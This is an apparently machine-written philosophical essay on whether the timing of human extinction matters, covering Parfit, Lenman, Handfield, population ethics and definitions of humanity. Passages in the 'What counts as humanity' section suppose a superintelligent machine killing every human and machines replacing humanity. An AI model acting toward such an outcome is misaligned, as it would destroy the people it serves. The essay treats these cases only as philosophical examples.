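# Does the timing of human extinction matter, and how should AI successors be valued?

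## The two questions and the terms they need

Human extinction is the permanent disappearance of the human species. Western philosophers mostly ignored the subject, because few people before the nineteenth century thought it possible. Philosophers who now study it ask whether extinction would be bad and, if so, what would be bad about it. Torres (2025) calls this field existential ethics in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*.

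Few people dispute that humanity will end someday. Coghlan notes in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?* that the Sun will swell into a red giant some billions of years from now and engulf the Earth. Descendants who had left for other stars would survive longer, but not forever, because stars will eventually stop forming. Thornley (2022) estimates in *Summary* that humanity still has over 200,000 years left if it lasts only as long as a typical mammalian species, and that the Earth could stay habitable for humans for another billion years.

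Suppose humanity dies out either 1,000 or 1,000,000 years from now, and lives go about equally well in every century until the end. Is the later end better? Now suppose humanity dies out in 1,000 years either way, but in one case it leaves behind machines that think, and perhaps feel, and perhaps care about some of the things people cared about, while in the other it leaves ruins and wildlife. Is the case with the machines better? If so, does it matter less that humanity ended early?

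The timing question is whether, given that humanity will end at some date, it is better for it to end later. This is different from forecasting when humanity will end. Someone who thinks extinction this century is almost certain and someone who thinks it is extremely unlikely can give the same answer, because neither estimate bears on which outcome would be better.

The timing question also differs from the question of whether causing extinction would be wrong. It belongs to axiology, the theory of which outcomes are better than others. Killing everyone would be wrong on nearly any moral view because it is killing, so its wrongness doesn't settle whether a long human future is better than a short one. Derek Parfit, the British philosopher whose work started much of this debate, separated the two questions with an example in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*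 (2017). He imagines that we discover how to live for a thousand years, in a way that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of these people dies. A person could think this outcome bad without thinking that anyone acted wrongly. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, likewise assumes that axiology has some bearing on what we ought to do, but allows that other considerations may too.

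Mogensen also notes that the word "later" can mislead. Someone might argue that extinction at any given moment is never much of a loss, because in the nearest alternative the same cause ends humanity slightly later. This reasoning gives plainly the wrong result when a pedestrian steps in front of a bus and dies. If the alternative is that she survives the crash with terrible injuries and dies of them a few weeks later, her death seems to be only a small loss to her. Mogensen borrows a remedy from Jeff McMahan's work on death, which is to compare what happened with a world where the cause is absent altogether and as much of the earlier history as possible is unchanged. The comparison between 1,000 and 1,000,000 years avoids the problem because both dates are specified.

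### Impersonal value and personal reasons

The claim that a later end would be better "in itself" is about impersonal value, which is the goodness or badness that an outcome has in itself, not for any particular person or from anyone's particular standpoint. In one of Parfit's examples, Clare can conceive a child now, who will have a disease and die at forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child, who will live to eighty. Both lives would be well worth living. Most people think it would be worse if Clare did not wait. Yet it would not be worse for the child who dies at forty, because that child would never have existed if Clare had waited. If this judgement is right, one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anyone.

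We can add to Parfit's version that Clare's father is ill and longs to hold a grandchild before he dies. That gives him, and probably Clare, a good reason to want the child now. They have this reason because of who they are, and a stranger comparing the two outcomes impartially need not share it. Much of what people feel about the human future may be like this, such as wanting their grandchildren to flourish or hoping that somebody will go on reading their books. Such reasons can be weighty without showing that the universe would be better if it contained humans in the year 900,000.

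Not everyone accepts that impersonal badness exists. On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, and Parfit admits that this is "not obviously mistaken". The view seems to imply that nothing would be bad about the thousand-year lives and the empty world after them. Parfit thought it deeply mistaken all the same, largely because of cases like Clare's. (He had once called the principle behind such judgements impersonal. In the 2017 paper he withdrew that suggestion and looked for a wider kind of person-affecting principle, but he kept the claim that matters here, that an outcome can be worse though worse for no one.)

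An event can also be bad for people without being bad overall. Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, grants that extinction would plausibly be bad for many of us, but leaves open whether the planet's continued existence is good overall, given how much suffering the Earth contains.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known thought experiment in the field comes from the closing pages of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Coghlan quotes. Parfit asks the reader to compare three outcomes:

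1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100%.

A war that kills 99% of people is worse than peace, and a war that kills 100% is worse still. The Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019) recounts that Parfit expected most people to say the difference between peace and the 99% war is the greater one, and most people do. Parfit himself thought the difference between the 99% war and the 100% war is "very much greater".

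With eight billion people alive, the 99% war kills about 7.9 billion, and the total war kills another 80 million. If only deaths counted, the step from peace to the 99% war would be 99 times as bad as the step from the 99% war to the total war. So anyone who agrees with Parfit must believe that the last 80 million deaths bring some further, enormous loss. The obvious candidate is the loss of everything that would have come afterwards.

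Theories of value differ on what that "everything" consists of. For people who value happiness, it is future happy lives. Parfit also had in mind people who care little about the total amount of happiness and value science, the arts and moral progress. He expected the highest achievements in these areas to come in future centuries. Coghlan reads the passage mainly as a point about moral philosophy, which Parfit thought had barely begun, and argues that the case is stronger if one counts the whole range of human achievement.

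The thought experiment bears directly on the timing question, because the survivors of the 99% war will also die out eventually. Comparing that war with the total one therefore means comparing a later extinction with an immediate one, and Parfit's verdict amounts to saying that later is far better.

Parfit's comparison is not a clean test, however, because the two wars also differ by 80 million violent deaths and the verdict assumes that the survivors recover. Finneron-Burns (2024), in *'Humanity'*, describes a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but can never rebuild the population. She doubts that this differs from extinction in any way that matters. Without recovery, most of the difference Parfit sees between the two wars disappears. The three outcomes also don't refute someone who rejects the verdict. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming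 extinct*, argues that it does not matter, impersonally, when humanity disappears, and answering him requires a theory of value.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres's terms for this disagreement are "going extinct", the process of dying out, and "being extinct", the state of the world afterwards. They roughly match dying and being dead. A person can fear a painful death but feel nothing about no longer existing, or can dread both.

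Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it involved suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Torres calls this the consensus view and sorts the rival positions by what they add to it.

- **Equivalence views** add nothing. Extinction is bad only insofar as the process of dying out is bad.
- **Further-loss views** hold that extinction is also bad because of what is lost once humanity no longer exists. The total view, on which an outcome is better when the sum of welfare over all lives is greater, leads to a view of this kind if future lives would on balance be good.
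- **Pro-extinctionist views** hold that it would be better for humanity no longer to exist, usually with the proviso that no one be killed to bring this about.

Torres illustrates the difference with a graph that plots the badness of a catastrophe against the number of people it kills. All three kinds of theorist can draw the same rising line up to the last death. At that point the equivalence theorist's line goes flat, the pro-extinctionist's falls, and the further-loss theorist's jumps by a small or very large amount, depending on how much the lost future was worth.

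These views are easier to tell apart in a case where no one is killed. Suppose that everyone freely decides to have no children and humanity dies out over a century or so. An equivalence theorist such as Jan Narveson would say that nothing bad has happened and that we had no duty to keep the species going. A further-loss theorist would call it a disaster. Torres finds this second view already in Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, who saw nothing wrong with celibacy but held that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, would welcome the outcome. He approves of this kind of extinction, which he calls dying-extinction, but condemns killing-extinction. The Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe environmental group, does not share his objection to killing and has called for someone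 to wipe out humanity with engineered pathogens. It is also possible to think an outcome better than the alternatives without thinking it good. Simon Knutsson, for example, holds that an empty world is the best possible world but would not call it a good one.

Torres, an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications", insists that the position is not complacent. A catastrophe that caused human extinction could be worse than any other disaster with a similar number of victims, because people who knew that humanity was ending would lose the usual comfort of knowing that others will live on.

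*Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, a reply in the same journal, objects that Torres never explains why these three positions are the main ones. That is a fair criticism of the paper, but the classification has a better rationale than Torres gives. The three positions are that being extinct makes things worse, makes them better, or makes no difference. They leave out only the views on which a world with future people and a world without them cannot be ranked.

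A more serious limit is that knowing which class a view belongs to does not always settle the timing question. For an equivalence theorist, if dying out would be equally bad in 1,000 years and in 1,000,000, neither date is better. A pro-extinctionist will normally prefer the earlier date, provided nobody has to be killed. But further-loss theorists can disagree among themselves. If the loss is happy lives that nobody gets to live, a later end makes it smaller. Other losses on Torres's list do not shrink with delay. The German philosopher Günther Anders thought that extinction would inflict a "second death" on everyone who had ever lived, because no one would be left to remember them. Extinction at any date would cause this loss in full, and after a million years more people would have lived and died to be forgotten. So the belief that being extinct is bad does not by itself imply that being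 extinct later is better.

### What counts as humanity

All of this assumes that we know what human extinction is. The simplest definition is biological, and says that humanity ends when the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies. Finneron-Burns tests this definition against some difficult cases. Besides her surviving couple, she imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason, so that the species lives on without complex language, art or science. In another case, every human being leads a wretched life, perhaps under a world tyranny. The species survives in all of these cases, but many people who fear extinction would find them about as bad.

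Philosophers who worry about humanity's long-term future often define "humanity" without reference to the human species. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential risks*, defined an existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life" or to its potential. By 2013 he was defining humanity by that phrase, arguing that the boundaries of biological species need not match anything we have reason to value. Torres points out that a superintelligent machine that killed every human being would itself be intelligent and would have originated on Earth, so humanity would not be extinct by this definition.

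*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defines humanity in a way that blocks part of this result. It counts as human both *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. A being has moral status if its interests count morally in their own right. Under this definition, a machine that killed its makers might still continue humanity, if it had comparable moral status and counted as our descendant. Intelligence without moral status would not be enough. Both terms are hard to apply, and biology gives little help in deciding whether a machine that people built is their descendant.

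Finneron-Burns proposes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her account, humanity is over in every one of her cases, and also if machines replace us, even if they can do everything we can. One reason she considers for requiring human bodies comes from Bernard Williams. On his view, it may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos which species makes the discoveries and the music, but it can matter to us that humans do. This may well describe what people care about, but it is a reason that humans have as humans, so it cannot by itself show that a world of flourishing machines would be impersonally worse. Her definition also has the odd implication that if a tyranny made every life wretched for a century and then fell, humanity would have gone extinct and come back, even though billions of people were alive throughout.

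A case from Mogensen shows how much depends on the choice. No human organisms remain, but many billions of emulated minds run on computer hardware. They were created from scans of human beings made long before, and each has a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. These minds are assumed to be conscious and to matter morally as much as we do. The table compares this case with two others.

| What "humanity" means | Machines without moral status replace everyone | Emulated minds replace everyone | *Homo sapiens* survives but can no longer reason |
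|---|---|---|---|
| The species *Homo sapiens* | Extinct | Extinct | Not extinct |
| Earth-originating intelligent life | Not extinct | Not extinct | Extinct |
| *Homo sapiens* and descendants of comparable moral status | Extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |

No two rows of the table match. Two people can both say that human extinction must never happen while one of them works to build minds that will replace *Homo sapiens*. Even Torres's classes depend on the definition, since someone who wants digital minds to replace our species is a pro-extinctionist if "humanity" means *Homo sapiens* but may be an ardent further-loss theorist if it means intelligent life.

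Mogensen observes that the emulated future will strike many of us as very different in value from what we usually picture as extinction. He thinks the definition we want depends on why we care about extinction, and he does not conclude that any single one is correct. People who want to conserve a particular valuable thing will look for descendants who resemble present humans in mind and body. Others care mainly that good values govern the future, and they can accept very strange descendants as long as the changes that produced them happened for the right reasons.

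That suggests keeping the word "humanity" for the species and asking separately what, if anything, of value outlives it. Mogensen takes this approach, asking about the survival of humans but counting the interests of every being with moral status when valuing the result. In these terms, the emulated minds are AI successors, meaning artificial minds that continue after humans are gone. Humanity is extinct in their world, but whether anything bad has happened is still an open question.

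## Lenman's argument that the date of extinction does not matter impersonally

Humanity can't last forever, so we can only ask when it would be better for it to end. Anyone who regrets extinction in 1,000 years therefore has to say why extinction in 1,000,000 years would be better. Lenman doubts that anyone can do this from an impersonal standpoint. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, reads him as holding that human extinction can be thought bad only from a "generation-centered perspective", that of people with a particular place in history.

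### The argument in steps

Handfield, in *A good exit*, quotes and discusses Lenman at several points. Together with Cholbi's summary, these passages suggest the following argument:

1. Humanity will die out at some date, whatever anyone does.
2. Whenever that happens, some generation will suffer the evils of being the last. A later date changes who suffers them but does not prevent them.
3. Human history has no goal or natural shape that an early end would cut short.
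4. Human survival does not serve a wider good such as biodiversity.
5. The extra generations that a later end would allow do not make the outcome better just by existing.
6. So, from an impersonal standpoint, it does not matter when humanity dies out.

In step 4, Lenman responds to a common reason for saving endangered species, that the living world is better with more kinds of creature in it. He points out that this is no reason to save a species that drives others to extinction, and humans are the prime example.

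Neither Handfield nor Cholbi reports how Lenman argues for step 5, but the conclusion depends on it. If good lives make the world better, and later extinction means more of them, then later extinction is better.

Lenman concludes cautiously that "it makes no very obvious difference" from an impersonal standpoint when these evils happen, given that they will happen sometime. The caution is appropriate because he argues by elimination, and a single good reason for the timing to matter that is missing from his list would defeat the argument.

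Handfield adds some candidates of his own and rejects most of them. One is that paintings and buildings would last longer if people were around to look after them. He imagines a meteorite that wipes out humanity and everything it has made. In a second version, the contents of the Uffizi Gallery survive for some years with nobody left to see them, but one person gets a hard kick in the shins before the end. Handfield finds it very hard to believe that saving the paintings would be worth the kick.

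Another candidate is progress. Handfield sees no value in making progress last longer for its own sake, since discovering the same chemical elements slowly would be no better than discovering them quickly. He takes more seriously the idea that the height of humanity's peak matters, which would favour delaying extinction because more time gives humanity more chances to reach a higher peak. He doesn't find this idea especially plausible but admits that he cannot refute it. Even so, it would favour delay only until the peak. The philosopher Thomas Hurka notes that many people think Muhammad Ali's boxing career would have been better without his last two fights. If the same is true of civilisations, a long decline after the peak would be a reason to end sooner.

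Parfit expected the greatest achievements to lie ahead of us. If he was right, this is an impersonal reason to prefer later extinction, and steps 1 to 4 do not rebut it. To reject this reason, Lenman would have to say that great achievements matter only to the people who care about them. The Uffizi case gives him some support, but only for works that nobody is left to enjoy.

### Why people want successors

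It can still be reasonable to dread extinction. Lenman compares the feeling to that of people who planned to have children and then discover that they can't. Infertility can frustrate some of a person's most cherished hopes. News that humanity was about to end would do the same to a whole generation, because many of the things people work for can fully succeed only if others carry them on. Someone who plants an oak wood or joins a campaign for a fairer society is counting on people not yet born.

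An AI-generated abstract of Lenman's paper describes the wish in more personal terms, as people wanting successors who will think about them and their work, much as parents want to leave behind someone they value. According to the abstract, this wish can be a central and virtuous part of an ethical life.

This gives people a generation-centred reason to care about the human future, meaning one that depends on their own place in the sequence of generations. The reason probably weakens with distance in time. Handfield remarks that if people gave up philosophy shortly after his death, this would threaten his projects much more than Plato's. Someone alive today therefore has a strong reason to want humanity to survive the next few centuries. They have perhaps only a faint reason to care whether it lasts from the year 900,000 to the year 1,000,000, although people alive in the year 900,000 would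 care a great deal.

Lenman thinks, roughly, that each generation can reasonably hope not to be the last without making a mistake about value, but would be mistaken to think this hope shows that one date of extinction is better for the world than another. The children's game of hot potato is similar. Players pass an object around until the music stops, and whoever is holding it loses. The player holding the potato always has a reason to want the music to continue. A spectator with no favourite has no reason to want it to stop at one moment rather than another, since somebody will lose whenever it stops.

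Other reasons can also outweigh generation-centred ones. According to the same abstract, Lenman thinks the wish for successors becomes pathological when people have children regardless of how badly the children's lives are likely to go. It is wrong to bring many people into the world knowing that they will suffer, although it is not always wrong to accept the ordinary risks of human life. Cholbi makes a similar point about the whole species, using a case in which environmental damage is causing the human population to collapse. We could still make sure that there are future generations, but their lives would be barely worth living. Cholbi thinks few people would want to create these generations merely so that someone would carry on our values. We might even see doing so as treating them merely as means.

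Handfield thinks the successors would not have to be human, because what matters is cultural continuity. Successors of another species could benefit us if they took up our culture and carried it on. But he thinks it would do nothing for us if unrelated aliens in a remote part of the universe happened to produce the achievements we hope for from our descendants. Neither Handfield nor Cholbi attributes to Lenman any view about machine successors, or about the argument by the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler that machines could carry human values forward.

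### Can a species die young?

The obvious reply to step 1 is that people can die too early even though everyone's death is certain. A woman who dies at twenty has lost a great deal, even though she would have been dead by a hundred and ten anyway. Many philosophers explain this with the deprivation account of death. As Cholbi states it, death at a particular time is bad for a person to the extent that living longer would have given her a better life overall. The account doesn't require that she could have lived forever. Handfield applies the same reasoning to the species, since the alternative to early extinction is later extinction. These two outcomes need not be equally good just because extinction is certain.

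Lenman needs a relevant difference between a person and a species. One difference is that the woman who dies at twenty herself misses the next sixty years. If humanity dies out early, most of the people who would have lived in the missing centuries never exist, so it is hard to say who has lost those centuries. The last people alive might lose some years of life, but so might the last people at any later date.

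Lenman contrasts a human life with the history of a species. Growth and ageing give a human life stages that don't depend on when it ends. A girl who dies at six dies young, and nobody could sensibly call her sixth year her old age. But the "childhood" of a species is just the early part of its history, however long that history turns out to be. Lenman says the present will seem to have been our species' childhood if humans go on for countless millennia, but if they disappear tomorrow, it will seem to some imaginary alien observers to have been our old age. He concludes that when a species ends early, nothing clearly corresponds to what is tragic about a person's early death.

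Species have a normal lifespan only in the sense of an average. Thornley's figure of 200,000 more years, for example, is based on how long mammalian species have typically lasted before dying out. A species doesn't grow frail as it approaches the average, and nothing goes wrong with one that lasts ten times as long. We would need some further reason to think that a species ought to last for the average time.

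Lenman allows that human history would have a shape if it were heading towards some goal that it would be tragic to miss, but he thinks very few people today believe that it is. Perhaps, though, history can be unfinished without having an overall goal. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) quotes the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon" because some of humanity's long-term endeavours are not yet complete. Lenman could share this feeling and attribute it to our own involvement in those endeavours. Bennett would not have objected much, since Knutzen reports that he ultimately regarded his attitude as a matter of personal preference.

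Someone could also care about how the human story ends. *Human Extinction, Narrative Ending, and Meaning of Life* (Trisel, 2016) discusses Joshua Seachris's argument that the way a narrative ends is important. Even if he is right, the ending does not have to come late to be good.

Lasting a long time may still seem good in itself, and Handfield finds this fairly plausible for individual lives. Mozart died at thirty-five and Haydn at seventy-seven, and both left an enormous amount of music. If we imagine that their lives contained equal amounts of good, Haydn's can still seem somewhat better because it was longer. To test the idea for a species, Handfield compares two possible histories of humanity. In one, humanity has the population of New York and lasts a fairly short time. In the other, it has the population of Swindon, an English town, and lasts far longer. He stipulates that we can match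 each life in the first history with an equally good life in the second.

As an invented example, suppose that everyone lives for eighty years. Then 8 million people at a time for 200 years and 200,000 people at a time for 8,000 years both come to 20 million lives. Handfield sees no reason to prefer either history. This seems right, so spreading the same lives over more time adds no value. But this gives Lenman only limited support, because later extinction would normally mean more lives rather than the same number over a longer period.

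### More time and more people

Cholbi's criticism concerns these additional lives. His main target is Samuel Scheffler, who argues that much of what we value depends on humanity outliving us, but Cholbi says the criticism applies to Lenman too. He asks us to imagine people who think that only experiences have value, judge actions by their consequences, and don't mind whether their own values survive them. They are what Galen Strawson calls "Episodics", people who have little sense of themselves as persisting through time and so have no life story to complete.

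Episodics would seem to have no generation-centred reasons, but they can still be sorry if humanity dies out, because more time allows more people to exist and have good experiences. They see every moment as an equally good opportunity for something valuable to happen. Cholbi suggests that their hope for a human future may be at least as admirable as the usual one. He finds something "strangely egoistic" in wanting later generations to exist so that they can complete one's own story.

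If Cholbi is right, Lenman cannot claim that only people who take the side of a particular generation can coherently think extinction is bad. But Cholbi says he is not arguing for the Episodics' outlook over Scheffler's. He also accepts that a longer history might not contain more value, because that depends on how people's lives would go.

Lenman might even welcome part of this view. If value counts equally whenever it occurs, then a later extinction is not better just for being later, and a short, crowded history can be as good as a long, sparse one. The Episodics want a later extinction only because it would add good lives, so their disagreement with him is over step 5.

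Much can depend on that step. In *The Risk that Humans Will Soon Be Extinct*, Leslie considers a future in which humanity spreads across its galaxy. He suggests that perhaps only one in a hundred thousand of all humans would then have lived as early as we do. The total number of humans would be about a hundred thousand times the number born so far.

Leslie doubts that humanity will colonise the galaxy. His reason is the doomsday argument, which he traces to the cosmologist Brandon Carter. Carter's principle is that we should not treat an observation as highly extraordinary when it could easily be fairly ordinary. Our position in history would be extraordinarily early if humanity colonised the galaxy, but fairly ordinary if it died out soon, because roughly a tenth of all the humans who ever lived would then be our contemporaries. Leslie admits that people disagree about how to apply the principle,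 but he concludes that the chance of colonising the galaxy cannot be high. He still urges us to make it as high as possible and to resist philosophers who argue that extinction would be no tragedy.

Even if the doomsday argument works, it is about how long humanity is likely to last, not how long it would be good for it to last. Leslie's advice needs the further assumption that the additional people would make things better, and Lenman disagrees with him about that. Lenman could also deny that he is one of the philosophers Leslie wants us to resist, since he thinks extinction would be a terrible misfortune for the people who lived through it. He denies only that it would be a smaller misfortune, impersonally, if it happened to other people later.

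Lenman could try to defend step 5 by appealing to the familiar thought that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to make happy people. Owen Clifton mentions this as a common objection to the utilitarian case for postponing extinction, in a paper whose abstract Queen's University has published.

A related defence comes from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) argues that for a contractualist, extinction can be wrong because of the pain, death and psychological trauma of existing people, but not because future people are never born or civilisation is lost. This only partly supports Lenman, because a contractualist could agree with Finneron-Burns about what makes extinction wrong and still think that a world with more flourishing people would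 be better.

### The last generation's loss

Handfield also questions step 2, and he can do so without claiming that extra lives make the world better. He divides the welfare of each generation into two parts:

$$w_i(n) = p_i + s_i(n)$$

Here $w_i(n)$ is the welfare of generation $i$ if there are $n$ generations in all. The term $p_i$ stands for "private" goods, which the generation produces and enjoys itself. The term $s_i(n)$ stands for "shared" goods, which it gets from later generations carrying on its projects. Only the shared goods depend on how long humanity lasts.

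Suppose every generation has 10 units of private goods and gets another 4 units if at least one generation follows it. The table compares a history of three generations with a history of four.

| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity ends after three generations | 14 | 14 | 10 | Never exists |
| Humanity ends after four generations | 14 | 14 | 14 | 10 |

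Each history has one generation that misses out on the shared goods, as predicted in step 2. But the third generation is better off in the longer history, and the fourth generation's disappointment doesn't cancel out that gain. The fourth suffers the misfortune of being last, but it would otherwise never have existed, so the longer history is not worse for it. The longer history is therefore better for some people and worse for nobody. Handfield argues that the same asymmetry appears in every possible history and always favours going on.

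This is a serious problem for Lenman because it relies on his own account of why extinction is bad for people. Handfield usually calls these reasons partial, since the generation affected feels them most strongly. But he adds that even a minimally benevolent outside observer would want that generation's projects to succeed.

Lenman could reply that an impersonal standpoint ignores who is who. An observer who sees only the numbers in the table finds one 10 in each row and an extra 14 in the second. To her, the longer history would differ only in having one more generation at 14, which returns us to the question of whether an extra generation makes things better. But this reply requires her to overlook a benefit to actual people that makes nobody worse off, and it is hard to see why impartiality should require that.

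Even so, the gain is small. If history ends after ten thousand generations instead of three, the third generation still gains 4 units, but the other 9,997 generations would not otherwise have existed, so on this way of counting their lives add nothing. Handfield assumes that projects need to continue for a substantial but finite time after our deaths, which might spread the gain over several generations without making it grow forever. So if this were the only impersonal reason for a later end, extinction in 1,000,000 years would be better than extinction in 1,000 years by about as much as a few generations care about being followed. Lenman would be wrong to say that the date makes no difference, but Parfit's "very much greater" would still need another justification.

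### When an earlier end would be better

Handfield's model also allows a generation's private goods to be negative. Suppose the fourth generation would live in terrible conditions and have −20 units of private goods. The third generation would still gain 4 units by having successors, so it would have a reason to create people with lives so bad that it would be better if they never existed. Handfield calls this a tragic conflict.

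Handfield thinks that if humanity lasts long enough, our descendants will almost certainly reach a point when all the remaining future lives would be wretched. A few bad centuries would not be enough, because good lives might follow and make up for the suffering. But the dying Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, the same will happen in any other solar system that humans reach, and the universe will run out of usable energy. At that point, impartial reasons would favour humanity ending sooner, though Handfield expects people to find this hard to see because they will still badly want successors.

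To get this result he assumes only that it is better for a population to exist if everyone in it is sufficiently well off, and better for it not to exist if everyone is sufficiently badly off. He chooses these assumptions partly because they favour a long human future. He therefore takes an intermediate position, on which extinction might greatly harm the last generations and deprive the world of good lives and achievements, but need not be an utter catastrophe and would eventually be a blessing.

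Lenman could accept much of this. In Handfield's impartial argument for an earlier end, the date matters only because the universe will become hostile and people would then live badly. The argument doesn't apply if we compare only dates before that happens, as in the original choice between 1,000 and 1,000,000 years. But if Lenman accepts that bad enough lives make the world worse, he has to explain why good lives don't make it better.

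Stoner (2024), in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species*, thinks that we should already prefer an earlier end. He argues against people who say we should colonise Mars because we have a duty to make the human species last as long as possible. Brian Patrick Green, who defends space settlement, claims that it is incoherent to argue on ethical grounds for the end of the only ethically aware creature we know of. Stoner answers with a story about an explorer called Bea, who crashes on a distant planet and can't contact Earth. She befriends the Rock Lobsters, gentle and intelligent creatures who have no concept of obligation. She then discovers that her brain waves are killing nearly everything on the planet. If she stays alive, thousands of species, including the Rock Lobsters, will be extinct within a decade. She looks for a technical solution, finds none, and lets herself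 die.

Bea is the only moral agent on the planet, and she doesn't know whether anyone is still alive on Earth. But her choice makes sense, because it is the only way to save what she values. This seems a good answer to Green. Lenman has no reason to reject it, since he doesn't think we owe it to the universe to last as long as possible either.

Stoner then argues that present-day humans are in much the same position as Bea. We have wiped out countless species and expect to wipe out more, even though we bear them no malice and many of us love them. Bea can't help the damage she does, and Stoner doubts that we can either, because humans seem to have driven large animals to extinction wherever they arrived, long before they had industry or agriculture. If we can change, he says, we have a duty either to do so or to die out, and we may not carry on as we are while hoping to become better people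 one day. He adds that dying out would be less demanding for us than Bea's situation was for her, because we would only have to stop having children.

Lenman's comparison with infertility suggests that this last step is too quick. If everyone stopped having children, the last generation would lose both the children they might have wanted and the people who would have carried on their work. Stoner recognises that extinction would mean a tragic loss of many human values, but Bea's story contains little of that loss. She is already cut off from everyone who could continue her projects, so for all she knows her death makes no difference to whether anyone continues them.

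If we can stop doing the damage, Lenman can also say that the date is not what matters, because a long and harmless human future would satisfy Stoner's duty just as well as extinction would. If we cannot stop, a later end means more destruction, and Lenman's indifference is harder to maintain. His own remark about biodiversity implies that the living world would do better without us. Handfield suggests that one could resist the idea that biodiversity is good in itself by pointing out that it seems to imply we should bring back the dinosaurs. He thinks a species' disappearance dismays us mostly because our own lives are poorer without it. That may explain why people miss a rare beetle, but it does not cover the suffering of elephants and octopuses, which is bad for them whether or not any human minds. If human survival inevitably causes such suffering, the date of our extinction does matter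 impersonally, and an earlier date would be better, other things being equal.

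## Counting lives: what a later end adds on different theories of value

A later end usually means that more people get to live. Lenman denies that this makes the outcome better, but most people who agree with Parfit about the two wars think it does. To judge between them we need a theory of value, and the main candidates disagree even about a very simple case.

Suppose 100 billion people will live whatever happens, each with a lifetime welfare of 50. Humanity then either dies out or survives long enough for another 100 billion people to live, each with a welfare of 40. A life with welfare below zero is not worth living, so the second group's lives are good, though somewhat less good than the first group's. Whether humanity dies out then or later does not affect anyone in the first group. In the table, $u_i$ is the lifetime welfare of person $i$ and $n$ is the number of people who ever live.

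| Theory | What it measures | Humanity ends early | Humanity ends late | The later end is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | $\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$ | 5,000 billion | 9,000 billion | Better |
| Average view | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$ | 50 | 45 | Worse |
| Critical-level view, with $c = 45$ | $\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - c)$ | 500 billion | 0 | Worse |
| Person-affecting view | Gains and losses to people who exist either way | No change | No change | Neither better nor worse |
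| Negative utilitarianism, with 10 units of ill-being in every life | Total ill-being (less is better) | 1,000 billion | 2,000 billion | Worse |

Of the five views, only the total view implies that the later end is better. On that view, each additional life worth living improves the outcome by the welfare it contains, however many people have already lived.

On the average view, the number of lives doesn't matter, only their average welfare. If the second group had a welfare of 60, the average would rise to 55 and the later end would be better. So on this view, a later end is better only if the later lives are better than the average so far.

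On the critical-level view, a new life improves the outcome only if its welfare exceeds some fixed level $c$. Whether a later end is better therefore depends heavily on where we set $c$. If $c$ were 30 instead of 45, the value in the example would rise from 2,000 billion to 3,000 billion, and the later end would be better after all.

Negative utilitarians count only ill-being, which is suffering and whatever else makes a life go badly, and a later end will almost always add some. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected that on this view it would be good to kill everyone painlessly with a sufficiently powerful weapon. Mogensen points out that killing all humans might not minimise suffering if animals remain. The theory does imply that it would be better if every creature that can suffer disappeared. Whether it favours an earlier end for humans depends on how they would otherwise affect the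 suffering of other creatures.

### The price of each theory

People look for alternatives to the total view mainly because of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. For any population of excellent lives, the total view implies that some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. In the example, ten trillion lives at a welfare of 0.5 would equal the first 100 billion in total value, and adding one more such life would make the larger population better. Parfit imagined such lives as containing nothing but muzak and potatoes. The total view therefore implies that a long enough history of these lives would be better than any short history of happiness, science and art.

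A critical level of 45 avoids this result, because each of those drab lives would count as −44.5. But adding a life at 44 would then make the world worse, although the person living it might be very glad to be alive. The theory also treats good and bad lives unequally. Adding one person at 20 and another at −20 changes the value by −90, whereas on the total view the value would stay the same.

Mogensen also discusses a version of the total view that separates higher goods, such as autonomy and understanding, from lower pleasures, such as listening to muzak. Higher goods take absolute priority, and lower pleasures only break ties, so no quantity of lower pleasures can outweigh a population with enough of the higher goods. Like the standard total view, this version gives a reason to want humanity to last, provided that future people have more than lower pleasures.

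The average view has a worse problem. Parfit imagined a world where nearly everyone's life is much worse than no life at all, and where any children they had would suffer slightly less than their parents. Having the children would raise the average, so the average view implies that having them would be better. Most philosophers find this absurd, but Mogensen and his colleagues found that the public is less sure. When given descriptions of specific populations, people tended to approve of adding miserable lives if this raised the average. They mildly disapproved when asked in the abstract, with a mean rating of 3.31 on a scale where 1 was very bad and 4 was neutral.

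### Animals in the calculation

The table counts only humans, but none of these theories justifies that restriction. Wild land vertebrates have declined by an average of 28% over about forty years, so a longer human future may mean far fewer animals. On the total view, this loss must be weighed against the human gain if the animals' lives are on the whole worth living. If wild animals mostly suffer, as some argue, there may be no loss. These two possibilities can imply opposite answers about when humanity should end, and nobody knows which is correct.

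On a critical-level view, a typical wild animal probably makes the world worse by existing, even if its welfare is positive, because its life is too short and hard to reach any critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Reducing wild animal populations then counts in humanity's favour. Some critical-level theorists would set a lower level for animals. But that brings back the repugnant conclusion, because, as Mogensen observes, enough ants with lives barely worth living would then be better than any population of flourishing humans.

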